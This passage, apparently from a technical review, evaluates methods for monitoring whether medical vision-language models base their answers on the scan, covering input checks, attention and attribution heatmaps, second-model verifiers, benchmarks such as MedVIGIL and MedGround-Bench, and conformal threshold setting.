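| Average over K reference scans | Token probabilities | K runs, or none with stored averages |
| Visual Grounding Score | Probabilities at every token | One more pass per token, about twice the time |
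| VIHD | Attention weights and control of the layers | 20 sampled answers, 11.6 seconds per question |
| BICR | Hidden states | One small network, no further run |

For a yes-or-no question, a hospital can run the model with and without the image at the same time. This doubles the computation but adds little delay if enough hardware is free. VIHD's 11.6 seconds was measured on a single NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip, and VASE took almost exactly as long. That may be acceptable for a report a radiologist will read later, but it would be slow for someone asking several questions about the same scan.

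BICR takes little compute to use, but each model needs its own probe. Training the probe beforehand requires thousands of questions with known answers, and the model must run twice on each. If the supplier updates the model, its hidden states may change, so the hospital should retest the probe and probably retrain it.

Commercial interfaces generally don't expose hidden states or attention weights, which rules out BICR and VIHD. If the supplier also withholds token probabilities, a monitor can only check whether the answer changed. That check would flag case A, even though the scan raised the odds of "yes" sevenfold.

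## Monitors that inspect the image, the attention map or the cited evidence

A monitor that runs the model twice measures how the output changes when the image changes. Other monitors use evidence outside the answer's probabilities. They check whether the image fits the question, map where the model attended, or search the scan for the findings the answer mentions.

### Checking that the image fits the question

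An input check asks whether the image could support any answer to the question. The monitor in *Detect Before You Leap* works as follows:

1. Measure how much the brightness varies across the image. If it hardly varies, treat the image as blank and refuse to answer.
2. Encode the image and the question with CLIP, which can turn text as well as images into vectors, and compute the similarity between the two vectors.
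3. Repeat the comparison inside the encoder. At each of its 32 layers, compare the question with every patch of the image and average the ten highest similarities.
4. Combine the results: score = 0.50 · final + 0.25 · late + 0.15 · gain + 0.10 · slope.
5. Ask the VLM to label the image as related, unrelated or blank when it answers the question.
6. Pass all these results to a small classifier, which releases the answer only if it judges the image to be related.

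In step 4, "final" is the similarity from step 2, "late" is the average from step 3 over the last 16 layers, "gain" is "late" minus the average over the first 16, and "slope" is the trend across all 32. The score also works with fixed thresholds in place of steps 5 and 6. The monitor then needs no training and can reject an image before the VLM runs.

The researchers tested it on questions from ten collections, five of them medical. They paired each question with the matching image, another image from the same collection, an image from a different collection, and a black image. These are the results for the full monitor with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the answering model:

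| Image paired with the question | Cases | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Matching image | 3,751 | 2,799 (75%) |
| Another image from the same collection | 3,751 | 752 (20%) |
| Image from a different collection | 3,751 | 147 (4%) |
| Black image | 3,751 | 0 |

The paper summarises such results as a "mirage rate", the share of all cases in which the monitor accepts a wrong or blank image. Here it is 899 of 15,004, or 6.0%. Across 14 VLMs it ranged from 5.9% to 7.2%, compared with 57.3% to 75.0% when the models answered without a monitor. The monitored rates would be higher for wrong images alone, because the total also includes matching images and black ones, which are trivial to catch. The monitor accepted 12% of the real but wrong images. It also refused a quarter of the questions that came with the right image, which would be a serious drawback in a clinic where nearly every image is the right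 one.

The brightness check's perfect score applies only to black images, since the test contained no noise or badly overexposed scans. The check also rejected 120 real images, mostly low-contrast ones, and 52 of these came from a single microscopy collection.

### Where the medical results fall to chance

Most of the accepted wrong images were medical. On the chest X-ray questions from ReXVQA, the monitor accepted 266 of 400 wrong radiographs from the same collection. It accepted 142 of 351 wrong images on a smaller set of chest questions, 145 of 400 on microscopy and 86 of 400 on pathology slides. Across the other six collections, it accepted 113 of 2,200 (5%).

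The similarity score has the same weakness. Its AUROC for separating matching images from others in the same collection was 0.497 on ReXVQA, 0.566 on pathology and 0.626 on the smaller chest set, but at least 0.816 on each of the other seven. When trained on the other nine collections and tested on ReXVQA, the classifier had a mirage rate of 24.4%. Wrong radiographs from the same collection made up 25% of the cases, so a monitor that accepted all of them and rejected everything else that was wrong would have about the same rate.

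Chance performance is understandable here because nothing in the image or the question shows that the radiograph belongs to another patient. If the question is whether there is an effusion, the wrong patient's chest radiograph can support an answer just as well as the right patient's. A hospital would have to catch the mistake by comparing the patient identifier in the image file with the one in the request.

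The layer-by-layer comparison adds little. The final similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.824 for distinguishing matching images from wrong ones, slightly higher than the combined score's 0.814. In a test with GPT-5.4, replacing the layer features with the final similarity lowered the full monitor's accuracy by only 0.2 points. A hospital could therefore start with the final similarity, which is easier to build and explain.

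Monitors that repeat or reword the question did worse at this task. Discrete semantic entropy over 11 sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.606, and rewording the question had an AUROC of 0.550. A probe of Qwen's hidden states reached 0.903, but it needs the same access to the model as BICR.

The full monitor added 174 milliseconds to a VLM call of 2,675 milliseconds on a Tesla T4, an older, fairly cheap data-centre chip. The added time excludes the self-assessment in step 5, which the baseline call already includes.

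### Asking a VLM to screen the image

A simpler input check uses only step 5, asking the VLM whether the image fits. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Claude Opus 4.8 chose the correct label in 87.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 81.9%, but Gemma3-4B did so in only 34.7%. Even when the wrong image came from a different collection, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's labels on ReXVQA questions had an AUROC of 0.500, the score a model would get by giving every image the same label.

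Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *MedObvious*, tested whether VLMs notice problems that a clinician would check for before reading a scan. They showed 17 models grids of four or nine medical images. In 1,175 of the 1,880 tasks, one image didn't belong because it showed the wrong body part, came from a different type of scanner, was flipped, or had some other obvious fault. In the other 705, nothing was wrong and the model had to report that. The table gives the accuracy of six models and a human expert:

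| | One image doesn't belong | Nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 22.7% |
| Lingshu-7B | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.6% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 73.1% | 14.8% |
| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% |

The right-hand column matters more for a monitor, since most hospital scans have no such fault. Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 97% of the grids with nothing to find. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the best model overall, averaging 63.2% against the expert's 88.4%. It did better when the fault was a wrong body part, a wrong view or a visibly impossible image (84.0%) than on basic checks of orientation and scanner type (68.8%).

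The wording of the task also changed the results. MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 86.1% when it had to identify the odd image out in its own words and 23.6% when it had to choose from a list. A hospital would therefore need to test the exact prompt it planned to use.

Khan and colleagues tested old or small versions of the commercial models, so current ones may do much better. A runtime monitor would also check a single scan against a question, which is a different task from spotting the odd image in a grid. Still, the false alarms are a good reason not to assume that a model able to write a radiology report can also screen its own input.

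### Why a valid scan passes every input check

Suppose a clinician uploads a sharp, correctly oriented chest radiograph of the right patient and asks whether the heart is enlarged. Every input check should accept the image. If the model then answers "yes" because that is the usual answer to such questions, these checks cannot detect its failure to use the image.

The similarity score had the same accuracy (83.5%) and mirage rate (7.5%) for all 14 VLMs because it never uses the VLM. It would give the same result for a model that reads every radiograph and for LLaVA-Med-7B, which answered "yes" to every question in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. The VLM's own label for the image doesn't show whether it used the image to answer either, because a model can recognise a chest radiograph and still take its answer from the text.

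Input checks are still useful for catching failed uploads, missing files and images of the wrong body part, where no answer could be grounded in the image. But when an image passes these checks, the model's answer may still not be grounded in it.

### What an attention map measures

A monitor could inspect the model's attention weights to check whether the model used a valid scan. In MedGemma, the weights from a text position to the image tokens form a 16 × 16 grid, which software can display as a heatmap over the scan. If the question is about the heart and the hottest area lies over the heart, the answer seems grounded.

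An image token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer, for example if it raises the scores for "yes" and "no" equally.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared MedGemma-4B's attention with boxes that radiologists had drawn on 637 PadChest radiographs. They averaged the attention from the last text token over layers 10 to 20, kept the strongest tenth, and measured how much of it overlapped with the radiologist's box and with three kinds of control box:

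| Box | Attention coverage |
|---|---|
| Drawn by the radiologist | 0.037 |
| Same box, shifted | 0.042 |
| Random box of varying size | 0.048 |
| Random box far from the finding | 0.052 |

The 95% interval for the radiologist's box is 0.031 to 0.044. This includes the figure for shifted boxes, so the result does not establish that the model attended less to the finding than to nearby areas. But the radiologist's box did not score clearly higher than the shifted boxes, as it should if the attention map followed the evidence. Results were similar for other groups of layers and for two fine-tuned versions of the model.

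A radiologist's box shows where a person would look, but a model might use something else, so Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured which parts of the image affected the answer. They covered each of the 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the margin fell, which takes 256 extra runs per question. They calculated the rank correlation between this drop and the attention each patch received. A faithful attention map would have a correlation near 1.

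For the three versions of MedGemma, the correlations on PadChest were −0.10, −0.05 and −0.17. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, they were between 0.05 and 0.06. All of these correlations, positive or negative, are too weak for a clinician to use attention to predict which areas mattered. Five other ways of making heatmaps did no better on PadChest, with correlations between −0.28 and 0.05.

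Covering single patches is an imperfect test because the rest of the scan may still show the finding, as with the masked boxes in the radiograph audit. This might explain a weak correlation, but it doesn't give a clinician a reason to trust the map.

On PadChest, LLaVA-Rad was the only model whose attention correlated positively with the measured effect, at 0.14. But it gave the same answer as it did from text alone 99.1% of the time, and only 0.5% of the measured effect fell inside the radiologists' boxes. Ranking the models by this correlation would therefore have put LLaVA-Rad first, even though it used the image least.

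### A comparison with ordinary classifiers

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran a further test on 643 cases from CheXlocalize, in which radiologists outlined the findings precisely. No VLM heatmap had more than 22% of its total weight inside the outline. To check the method, they made heatmaps for two conventional X-ray classifiers and report that these passed. They take this as evidence that the problem lies in the VLMs' maps, not in the test.

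Their published figures support this less clearly for DenseNet121, one of the classifiers. Its hottest point fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, 12.5 points more than in a shuffled comparison. For the MedGemma version with adapters in five layers, a map that combined attention with gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in each weight) scored 39.7%, 17.1 points above its own shuffled comparison. DenseNet121 also placed only 20.9% of its weight inside the outline, so the 22% ceiling isn't specific to VLMs.

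Some of MedGemma's maps seem to contain information about where the finding is on this dataset, but far too little for a monitor to use them to judge individual answers. Even in the best map, the hottest point fell outside the finding about half the time.

The total amount of attention on the image is no better as a signal. *Detect Before You Leap* reports this measure for Gemma3-4B, with 80 cases per condition. Relative attention per image token averaged 0.223 for matching images and 0.155 for unrelated ones, and the layer-by-layer curves for the two conditions were nearly identical. The average was highest, at 0.277, when the model received an image but no question. Blocking attention to the image in one layer made later layers attend to it more, so a low value in any one layer is not very informative.

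### Eleven attribution methods

Besides using attention, attribution methods can produce a heatmap by using gradients, hiding parts of the image, or prompting the model to mark the location of its evidence. To compare these methods fairly, researchers need cases in which they know which region the model used.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark of such cases, called MedGround-Bench. They started with 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes in three collections of chest radiographs. For each of six open models, a case had to pass three tests:

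1. The model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether the finding is present.
2. The answer changes to "no" after an image editor, RadEdit, removes the finding from the marked region.
3. The answer stays "yes" when RadEdit changes the rest of the image instead.

This left 1,880 cases in which the models answered directly and 2,060 in which they reasoned step by step. The researchers scored each method by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and expert boxes divided by the area that either covers. An IoU of 100% is a perfect match. The table gives results for direct answers, with the time per case:

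| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout (combines all layers) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.8% | 0.43 |
| Best single attention head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% | 0.42 |
| GradCAM (gradients) | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% | 0.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% | 7.60 |
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% | 2.64 |
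| RISE (hides random halves of the image) | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% | 2.49 |
| Model draws its own box | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% | 1.09 |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% | 1.65 |

Gradient-weighted attention probably highlighted nearly the entire radiograph on two of the three collections, which makes its apparent lead over the other older methods there misleading. It covered at least 99.9% of the expert boxes, and its IoU equalled the share of its highlighted area that lay inside them. Both would also be true of a box drawn around the whole radiograph.

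Gradient-weighted attention marks almost the whole image, so it is a useful baseline. Its IoU averages 26.3% over all 1,880 cases. Xiong and colleagues tuned the thresholds of three other methods on separate cases, which raised those methods' IoUs to between 25.3% and 26.4%, about the same as the baseline.

These failures are more serious than those on PadChest because the marked region demonstrably mattered in every case. But the benchmark doesn't test how the methods behave when the model ignores the scan, because it excludes those cases by design. A heatmap scaled from its own lowest to highest value always has a hot area, even if the image had almost no effect, and for a monitor this is a worse problem than highlighting the wrong region.

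### What MedFocus adds

Xiong and colleagues also propose their own method, MedFocus, which tests named parts of the chest instead of single patches:

1. Locate 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, by matching the scan to a labelled normal radiograph.
2. Black out a box around each region in turn, and around four pairs of regions, such as both lungs.
3. For each altered scan, calculate how much the log-probability of the original answer falls.
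4. Report the region with the largest fall. If no region cuts the answer's probability to less than 75% of its original value, report the whole image.

Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.90 with the full scan, 0.85 with the heart hidden and 0.30 with both lungs hidden. Dividing by the full-scan probability gives 0.94 for the heart and 0.33 for the lungs, so MedFocus reports the lungs. The clinician gets the name of the structure as well as its location, whereas a heatmap shows only the location.

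Its average IoU was 37.9%, compared with about 26% for the tuned alternatives. The gain was large on ImaGenome and PadChest-GR but small on VinDr-CXR, where the method scored 14.9% and occlusion scored 13.6%. The expert boxes in VinDr-CXR are much smaller, and a method that can only choose among whole lungs, the heart and similar structures can't outline a nodule.

On ImaGenome, the reported region included the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%. This is reasonable because most of the questions concerned the lungs, but a fixed box around both lungs might also have scored well and would be a useful comparison for anyone considering the method.

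MedFocus took 1.65 seconds per case on an A100 chip, about three times as long as GradCAM but less time than occlusion. It needs 15 extra passes through the model and the probability of the original answer under each altered scan, so it cannot be used through most commercial interfaces.

Step 4 could serve as a grounding monitor because it can find that no region mattered. That result was less common in the benchmark cases than in cases where the answer was correct but failed the editing tests, which is encouraging. Before using it as a flag, a hospital would still need to know its miss rate and false alarm rate, measured against labels from image swaps.

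The flag also depends on the length of the answer. MedFocus adds up the falls in log-probability over every word and ignores rises. If the log-probability of each word in a 100-word explanation falls by 0.003, the total is 0.3 and the ratio is 0.74, below the threshold. Xiong and colleagues found that the "no region" result was much rarer when models reasoned step by step, and suggest that reasoning encourages models to use the anatomy. Longer outputs may explain some of the difference.

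Black boxes also raise the earlier problem that several models tend to answer "no" to any strange image. The researchers checked for this by hiding a control box of the same size elsewhere. The probability of the original answer averaged 0.57 with the control box hidden and 0.22 with the chosen region hidden. This suggests that the region mattered, but the comparison favors MedFocus because it had picked the box with the largest effect out of 15.

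### Looking for the answer's findings with a second model

An independent verifier extracts each finding from the VLM's answer, such as "left pleural effusion", and uses a second model to check whether that finding is in the scan and, ideally, to locate it. If the second model can't find it, the verifier flags the answer. This works with any commercial VLM because it needs only the scan and the text of the answer. It can also catch mistakes the VLM makes with high confidence, since it doesn't use the VLM's confidence.

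A verifier can check only what the answer mentions, so it cannot detect that the answer omitted a tumour. A statement such as "no pneumothorax" is also harder to verify than a positive finding, because the verifier has to search both lungs instead of checking a specific region.

Suppose a model ignores the scans and answers "yes" to 1,000 questions about findings, of which 810 are present. A perfect verifier would confirm the 810 correct answers and flag the 190 wrong ones. A verifier that is right 80% of the time in both groups would confirm 648 of the correct answers and 38 of the wrong ones. The error rate among accepted answers would fall from 19% to 5.5%, but 162 of the 314 flagged answers would be correct.

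The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the verifier is another VLM, it may also answer "yes" because the question mentions cardiomegaly, and so confirm the first model's error. An image-only classifier avoids this because it receives no question. But the one in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues was right on only 72.2% of questions about findings, so its errors would produce many false alarms.

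Locating the finding is harder still. Xiong and colleagues asked VLMs to draw a box around the evidence for their answers. In cases where the answers had depended on the marked region, the average IoU was only 2.5% to 8.2%. A model can therefore use part of a scan and still be unable to point to it, so a monitor that required a correct box would reject most of these grounded answers.

Specialised locating models can also fail, by marking too much of the image or too little. Xiong and colleagues replaced the part of MedFocus that finds anatomical regions with other models. With Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model that finds objects from a text description, the final boxes covered 99.8% of the expert-marked area, but only 27.7% of the area inside the boxes was expert-marked. With RadZero, a model designed for radiology, 59.7% of the highlighted area was correct, but it covered only 9.3%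 of the expert-marked area. A verifier that marked regions as Grounding DINO did would find support for almost any claim, while one that marked them as RadZero did would miss most real findings.

*Detect Before You Leap* reports similar trouble with SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes. SAM3 missed relevant areas in some matching scans and sometimes outlined irrelevant areas in unrelated or blank images. The paper gives examples but no error rates, and rejects SAM3 as a detector.

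### A confirmed finding may still be ungrounded

In the example of the model that ignores every scan, even a perfect verifier would accept 810 of 1,000 ungrounded answers, because those answers correctly report a finding that is in the image. The verifier compares the answer with the image, but groundedness depends on how the model reached the answer.

MedGround-Bench gives a rough measure of how often this might happen. Experts had marked every finding in the original 6,170 questions, so a perfect verifier would confirm every correct "yes". Based on the published percentages, the six models gave about 18,090 correct direct answers, of which 1,880 (10%) also passed the two editing tests. The share was 17% for MedGemma-4B, 12% for MedGemma-1.5-4B and 6% for Gemma3-4B.

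The other 90% weren't all ungrounded. RadEdit may have left traces of the finding, or the model may have used evidence outside the box, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. An answer also failed if changing the rest of the image affected it, even if the marked region mattered too. The 10% is therefore best read as the share of answers with good evidence of grounding in the marked region. A verifier would give all 18,090 answers the same result, so it couldn't help a clinician identify that 10%.

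Asking the model to cite a region as well as a finding doesn't ensure that it used the image. The heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal chest radiograph, so a model could give a plausible box for cardiomegaly from general knowledge of anatomy. A correct box is stronger evidence for a small nodule, whose position the model can't guess, but locating methods are weakest on small findings.

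## How to test a monitor before clinical use

A hospital can't tell from a monitor's design how many ungrounded answers it will catch. It has to run the monitor on cases where it knows which answers depended on the scan, and count. A sound test has six steps:

1. State whether the monitor should catch wrong answers or ungrounded ones.
2. Collect questions that a model can't answer reliably without the image.
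3. Label each of the model's answers as grounded or ungrounded by changing the image.
4. Fix the threshold on one set of patients.
5. Test the monitor once on patients from other hospitals.
6. Report the results by finding, view, scanner and patient group.

The order matters because a team that has already seen its results can easily adjust an earlier choice to improve them.

### Errors or ungrounded answers

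A monitor that only detects errors can look as if it detects ungrounded answers. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and grounding makes no difference to what it flags. The model gives 300 ungrounded answers, half of them wrong, and 700 grounded answers, a tenth of them wrong. These are the flags:

| | Ungrounded answers flagged | Grounded answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
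| Correct | 15 of 150 (10%) | 63 of 630 (10%) |
| Wrong | 105 of 150 (70%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| All | 120 of 300 (40%) | 112 of 700 (16%) |

The rows above the bottom one show no ability to detect ungrounded answers, because the monitor flags grounded and ungrounded answers equally often when correctness is held fixed. The bottom row suggests some ability only because the ungrounded group contains more errors. A hospital that saw only the totals would expect the monitor to catch 40% of ungrounded answers, but it catches only 10% of the ungrounded answers that are correct. Missing these matters because the model would give the same answer to the next patient, for whom it may be wrong.

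The hospital needs a table like this for every VLM it plans to use. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, so it had no grounded answers from which to calculate a false alarm rate. Even among models that received the radiographs, the probabilities can differ greatly in how well they predict the correct answer. Lotfinia and colleagues measured how well p(yes) separated questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those whose correct answer was "no". The AUROC was 0.748 for Gemma-4-26B, 0.588 for the text-only MedGemma and 0.462 for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which is below chance. A monitor built on these probabilities might work on Gemma and fail on Mistral, and averaging its results over both models would hide the difference.

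### Finding and repairing text shortcuts

To collect questions that need the image, researchers have to find the cues in the text and remove them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, did this with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical collections. They began by giving models only part of each question. These are the average accuracies of 13 configurations of open models, where guessing would score about 22%:

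| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

The answer options alone contain cues to the correct answer. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to guess from the options, without the question or image, and it scored 57.8% on one collection where chance was 20%.

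One such cue is length, since exam writers tend to describe the correct option in more detail. Suppose the correct option is "pulmonary embolism with right heart strain" and a wrong one is "pneumonia". A repair would lengthen the wrong option to, say, "pneumonia with a small pleural effusion on the left" and leave the correct one unchanged. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 make edits of this kind to 306 questions, then ran 17 model configurations on both versions. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points after the edits. Models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often.

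A longer wrong option may also be more plausible, which would make the question harder for reasons unrelated to length. To check, the researchers shortened the correct option instead and showed the models only the options. The models then chose the correct option 6.8 points less often. On 21 questions where the text was unchanged, the difference was only 0.3 points, so length itself seems to act as a cue. Editing words such as "always" and "never" in wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and editing locations that appeared only in the correct option lowered it by 4.8 points.

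Automated repairs need medical review. Experts judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to the options medically valid, so about one in twenty was not.

Wang and colleagues made MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions, by filtering and repairing a pool of 4,432. Accuracy on it is 5.2% with the text alone and 26.6% with the image. Guessing would score at least 20%, so the text of these questions steers models away from the correct answer. Favoring questions that models get wrong without the image would have this effect, and Wang and colleagues selected partly for difficulty and dependence on the image.

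The low accuracy of text-only answers here, about 5%, helps in testing a monitor because the removal test mislabels only about 5% of a perfect reader's answers. But it also means that nearly every ungrounded answer in the set is wrong. A monitor that only detects errors would therefore appear to detect ungrounded answers, and the set could hardly test whether a monitor catches ungrounded answers that are correct.

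The questions may also be faulty. Wang and colleagues sorted 70 wrong answers by cause, and the largest group, with 29, came from problems with the question or its data. A hospital should remove such questions before it scores a monitor's flags.

A better target is text-only accuracy exactly at chance. For yes-or-no questions, a hospital can achieve this by asking each question about equal numbers of scans with and without the finding. A model that answers from the question alone gives the same answer for every scan, so it is right on exactly half of them.

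### MedVIGIL as a worked test set

A hospital could also start from an existing set with closer medical supervision. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 cases drawn from public collections of radiology questions, captioned medical images and chest radiographs. Two radiologists annotated every case separately, agreeing on the correct option in 94.0% of cases, and a third settled their disagreements. A fourth radiologist, who was from another institution and had not helped build the set, answered the questions for comparison with the models.

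Each case has one ordinary question and two trap questions, each with five answer options. For a radiograph showing a pneumothorax at the top of the right lung, the ordinary question is whether there is a right apical pneumothorax. One trap question is how large the left apical pneumothorax is, and the only correct option is that the premise is wrong. GPT-4o accepted the premise and chose an answer, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected it. The silent failure rate is the share of trap questions on which a model chooses neither the correction nor the refusal.

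Jiang and colleagues also covered the region that the radiologists had marked as relevant. The correct option then was to decline to answer. They tested 16 models in April and early May 2026, so later models may do better. The table gives results for the radiologist and four of the models:

| | Ordinary questions correct | Silent failure rate | Declined when the region was covered | Composite score |
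|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | 86.5% | 83.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | 41.7% | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | 13.5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | 49.0% | 61.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 44.1 |

The best model therefore failed silently almost four times as often as the radiologist, although this comparison relies on one person's answers. The difference was largest when the relevant region was covered. Jiang and colleagues report a gap of 44.8 points in that case, but they compare the radiologist with Claude. GPT-5.5 declined more often than Claude, so the gap between the radiologist and the best model is 37.5 points.

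The composite score is the harmonic mean of three scores, for capability, safety and grounding, and the grounding score has a flaw. Write A for accuracy when only the marked region is visible and B for accuracy when that region is covered. Then

grounding = ½ [(A − B + 50) + B] = ½ (A + 50)

B cancels out of the composite score, except for a cap that none of the tested models reached. The composite therefore does not reflect how often a model declines to answer when the evidence is missing, which is where the models did worst. A reader who answered every question perfectly would score 75 for grounding and 90 overall. A hospital should look at the separate columns rather than the composite.

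A low silent failure rate isn't evidence of grounding either. Jiang and colleagues gave the same traps to DeepSeek V4 Pro without any images. It failed silently on 37.8% of them, less often than 10 of the 16 models that had the images. A model can reject a false premise because the question looks suspicious.

Removing the images from the ordinary questions lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy from 75.0% to 5.3%, and Jiang and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of how much the images contribute. But 5.3% is well below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-5.5 probably chose the option to decline, which counts as wrong on an ordinary question. If so, the drop doesn't show what the model would have answered from the text alone. Gemini 3 Flash still scored 36.0% without images, so the text helps with some questions.

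Jiang and colleagues used their question set to test models, but a hospital could also use it to test a monitor. It would run its VLM on the 300 ordinary questions and 600 traps, and the monitor on every answer. The miss rate would be the share of silent failures that the monitor accepts, and the false alarm rate would be the share of correct ordinary answers that it flags. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published percentages imply 132 silent failures and 236 correct ordinary answers. Only 21 of the silent failures would involve the most urgent findings, where a mistake is most dangerous. The results would also apply only to errors in which the model accepts a false premise, not to ungrounded answers in general.

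### Labelling the answers

Which answers are ungrounded depends on the model, so they cannot be labeled in advance in a test set. The hospital has to run its own VLM on each question with several other patients' scans, some with the finding and some without, and check whether the answer changes according to whether the finding is present.

The covered regions in MedVIGIL are a weaker basis for labels, because a model may find enough evidence to answer in the rest of the scan, as the radiologists did in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues. In that case, either answering or declining can be reasonable, depending on the instructions.

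Even a small share of wrong labels can distort the results. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 ungrounded answers and 10% of 900 grounded ones. If the labelling procedure mislabels 5% of the grounded answers as ungrounded, it adds 45 answers to the ungrounded group, and the monitor flags only 4 or 5 of them. The monitor's apparent sensitivity (the share of ungrounded answers it flags) drops from 80% to about 58%. A third label, "unclear", helps with answers whose swaps disagree. The hospital can calculate the results twice, counting the unclear answers first as grounded and then as ungrounded, and report the range.

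### Setting a conformal threshold

A threshold chosen by eye comes with no guarantee. Conformal methods give one, under a single assumption about the patients. For a limit on the miss rate, the procedure is:

1. Collect n answers that the swaps showed to be ungrounded, and compute the monitor's suspicion score for each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, α.
3. Multiply α by n + 1 and round down to get k.
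4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold.
5. Flag every new answer that scores at or above the threshold.

With 199 ungrounded answers and a limit of 10%, k is 20. If the model gives another ungrounded answer from the same population, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses the answer only if its score is among the lowest 20, which has a probability of 20/200, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how the scores are distributed.

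A monitor can meet the guarantee and still be useless. One whose score was pure noise would meet it by flagging about 90% of all answers, including grounded ones, so the hospital has to measure false alarms separately.

The guarantee also holds only on average. With 99 ungrounded answers and a 1% limit on the miss rate, the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. If many hospitals set thresholds this way, their miss rates would average 1%, but each hospital would have a 37% chance (0.99^99) of exceeding 1%. Using the lowest of 299 scores instead reduces that chance to 5%.

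The assumption fails when the patient mix changes. Suppose ungrounded answers about outpatients tend to have high suspicion scores, so the monitor misses 5% of them, while it misses 30% of those about intensive-care patients. The table shows what happens when the same monitor moves to a hospital with sicker patients:

| | Outpatients' share of ungrounded answers | Intensive-care share | Overall miss rate |
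|---|---|---|---|
| Where the threshold was set | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% |
| New hospital | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% |

The miss rate doubles even though the model, the monitor and the threshold are the same. The new hospital has more of the patients whose answers get low scores, so a new ungrounded answer is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. Even in the first row, the 10% limit holds only on average, and the miss rate for intensive-care patients is 30%.

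If a hospital knows how its patient mix differs from the calibration set, it can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble its own patients. If a new scanner or a model update changes the scores within each group, this reweighting doesn't help and the hospital needs new labelled cases.

If only the frequency of ungrounded answers changes, a limit on the miss rate remains valid because it is calculated from ungrounded answers alone, but a limit on the share of accepted answers that are ungrounded does not. The hospital should therefore be clear about which limit it has set.

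### One test at other hospitals

After setting the threshold, the hospital should keep everything else that affects the result unchanged, including the model version, the prompt and image preparation. Then it should test the monitor once. If it tried 20 worthless monitors, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

The best recent example of such a test concerns image classifiers, not VLMs. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on radiographs from other NIH patients, on 720 from Stanford and on 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi, for up to 12 findings each.

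They compared three signals that might reveal a wrong decision:

- The margin is the distance between the classifier's output and its threshold for that finding.
- Test-time augmentation measures how much the output changes when the radiograph is mirrored.
- The saliency signal measures how strongly a heatmap of the decision concentrates on the chest, compared with an even spread over the image.

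The main question was whether these signals could detect false positives, the findings that the classifier reported but the patient didn't have. The table gives results for DenseNet-121. Its last row shows the effect of adding the saliency signal to a detector that already combined the margin with test-time augmentation.

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported findings that were wrong | 63.6% | 47.1% | 56.6% |
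| AUROC of the margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| AUROC of the saliency signal | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Change in AUROC from adding saliency | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |

The margin was modestly useful in every case. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's reported findings were wrong, but among the half with the largest margins, 42.1% were. For the vision transformer, the margin was the best single signal at all three sites. Test-time augmentation did slightly better than the margin only for DenseNet-121 at Stanford (0.616 against 0.607).

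The saliency result shows that adding a signal to a detector can make it worse at a new site. At NIH, among decisions with similar margins, those whose heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the combined detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that the decision was correct, so the detector did worse than it would have without the heatmaps. Even when Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on Hanoi cases, the heatmaps didn't clearly help it find false positives.

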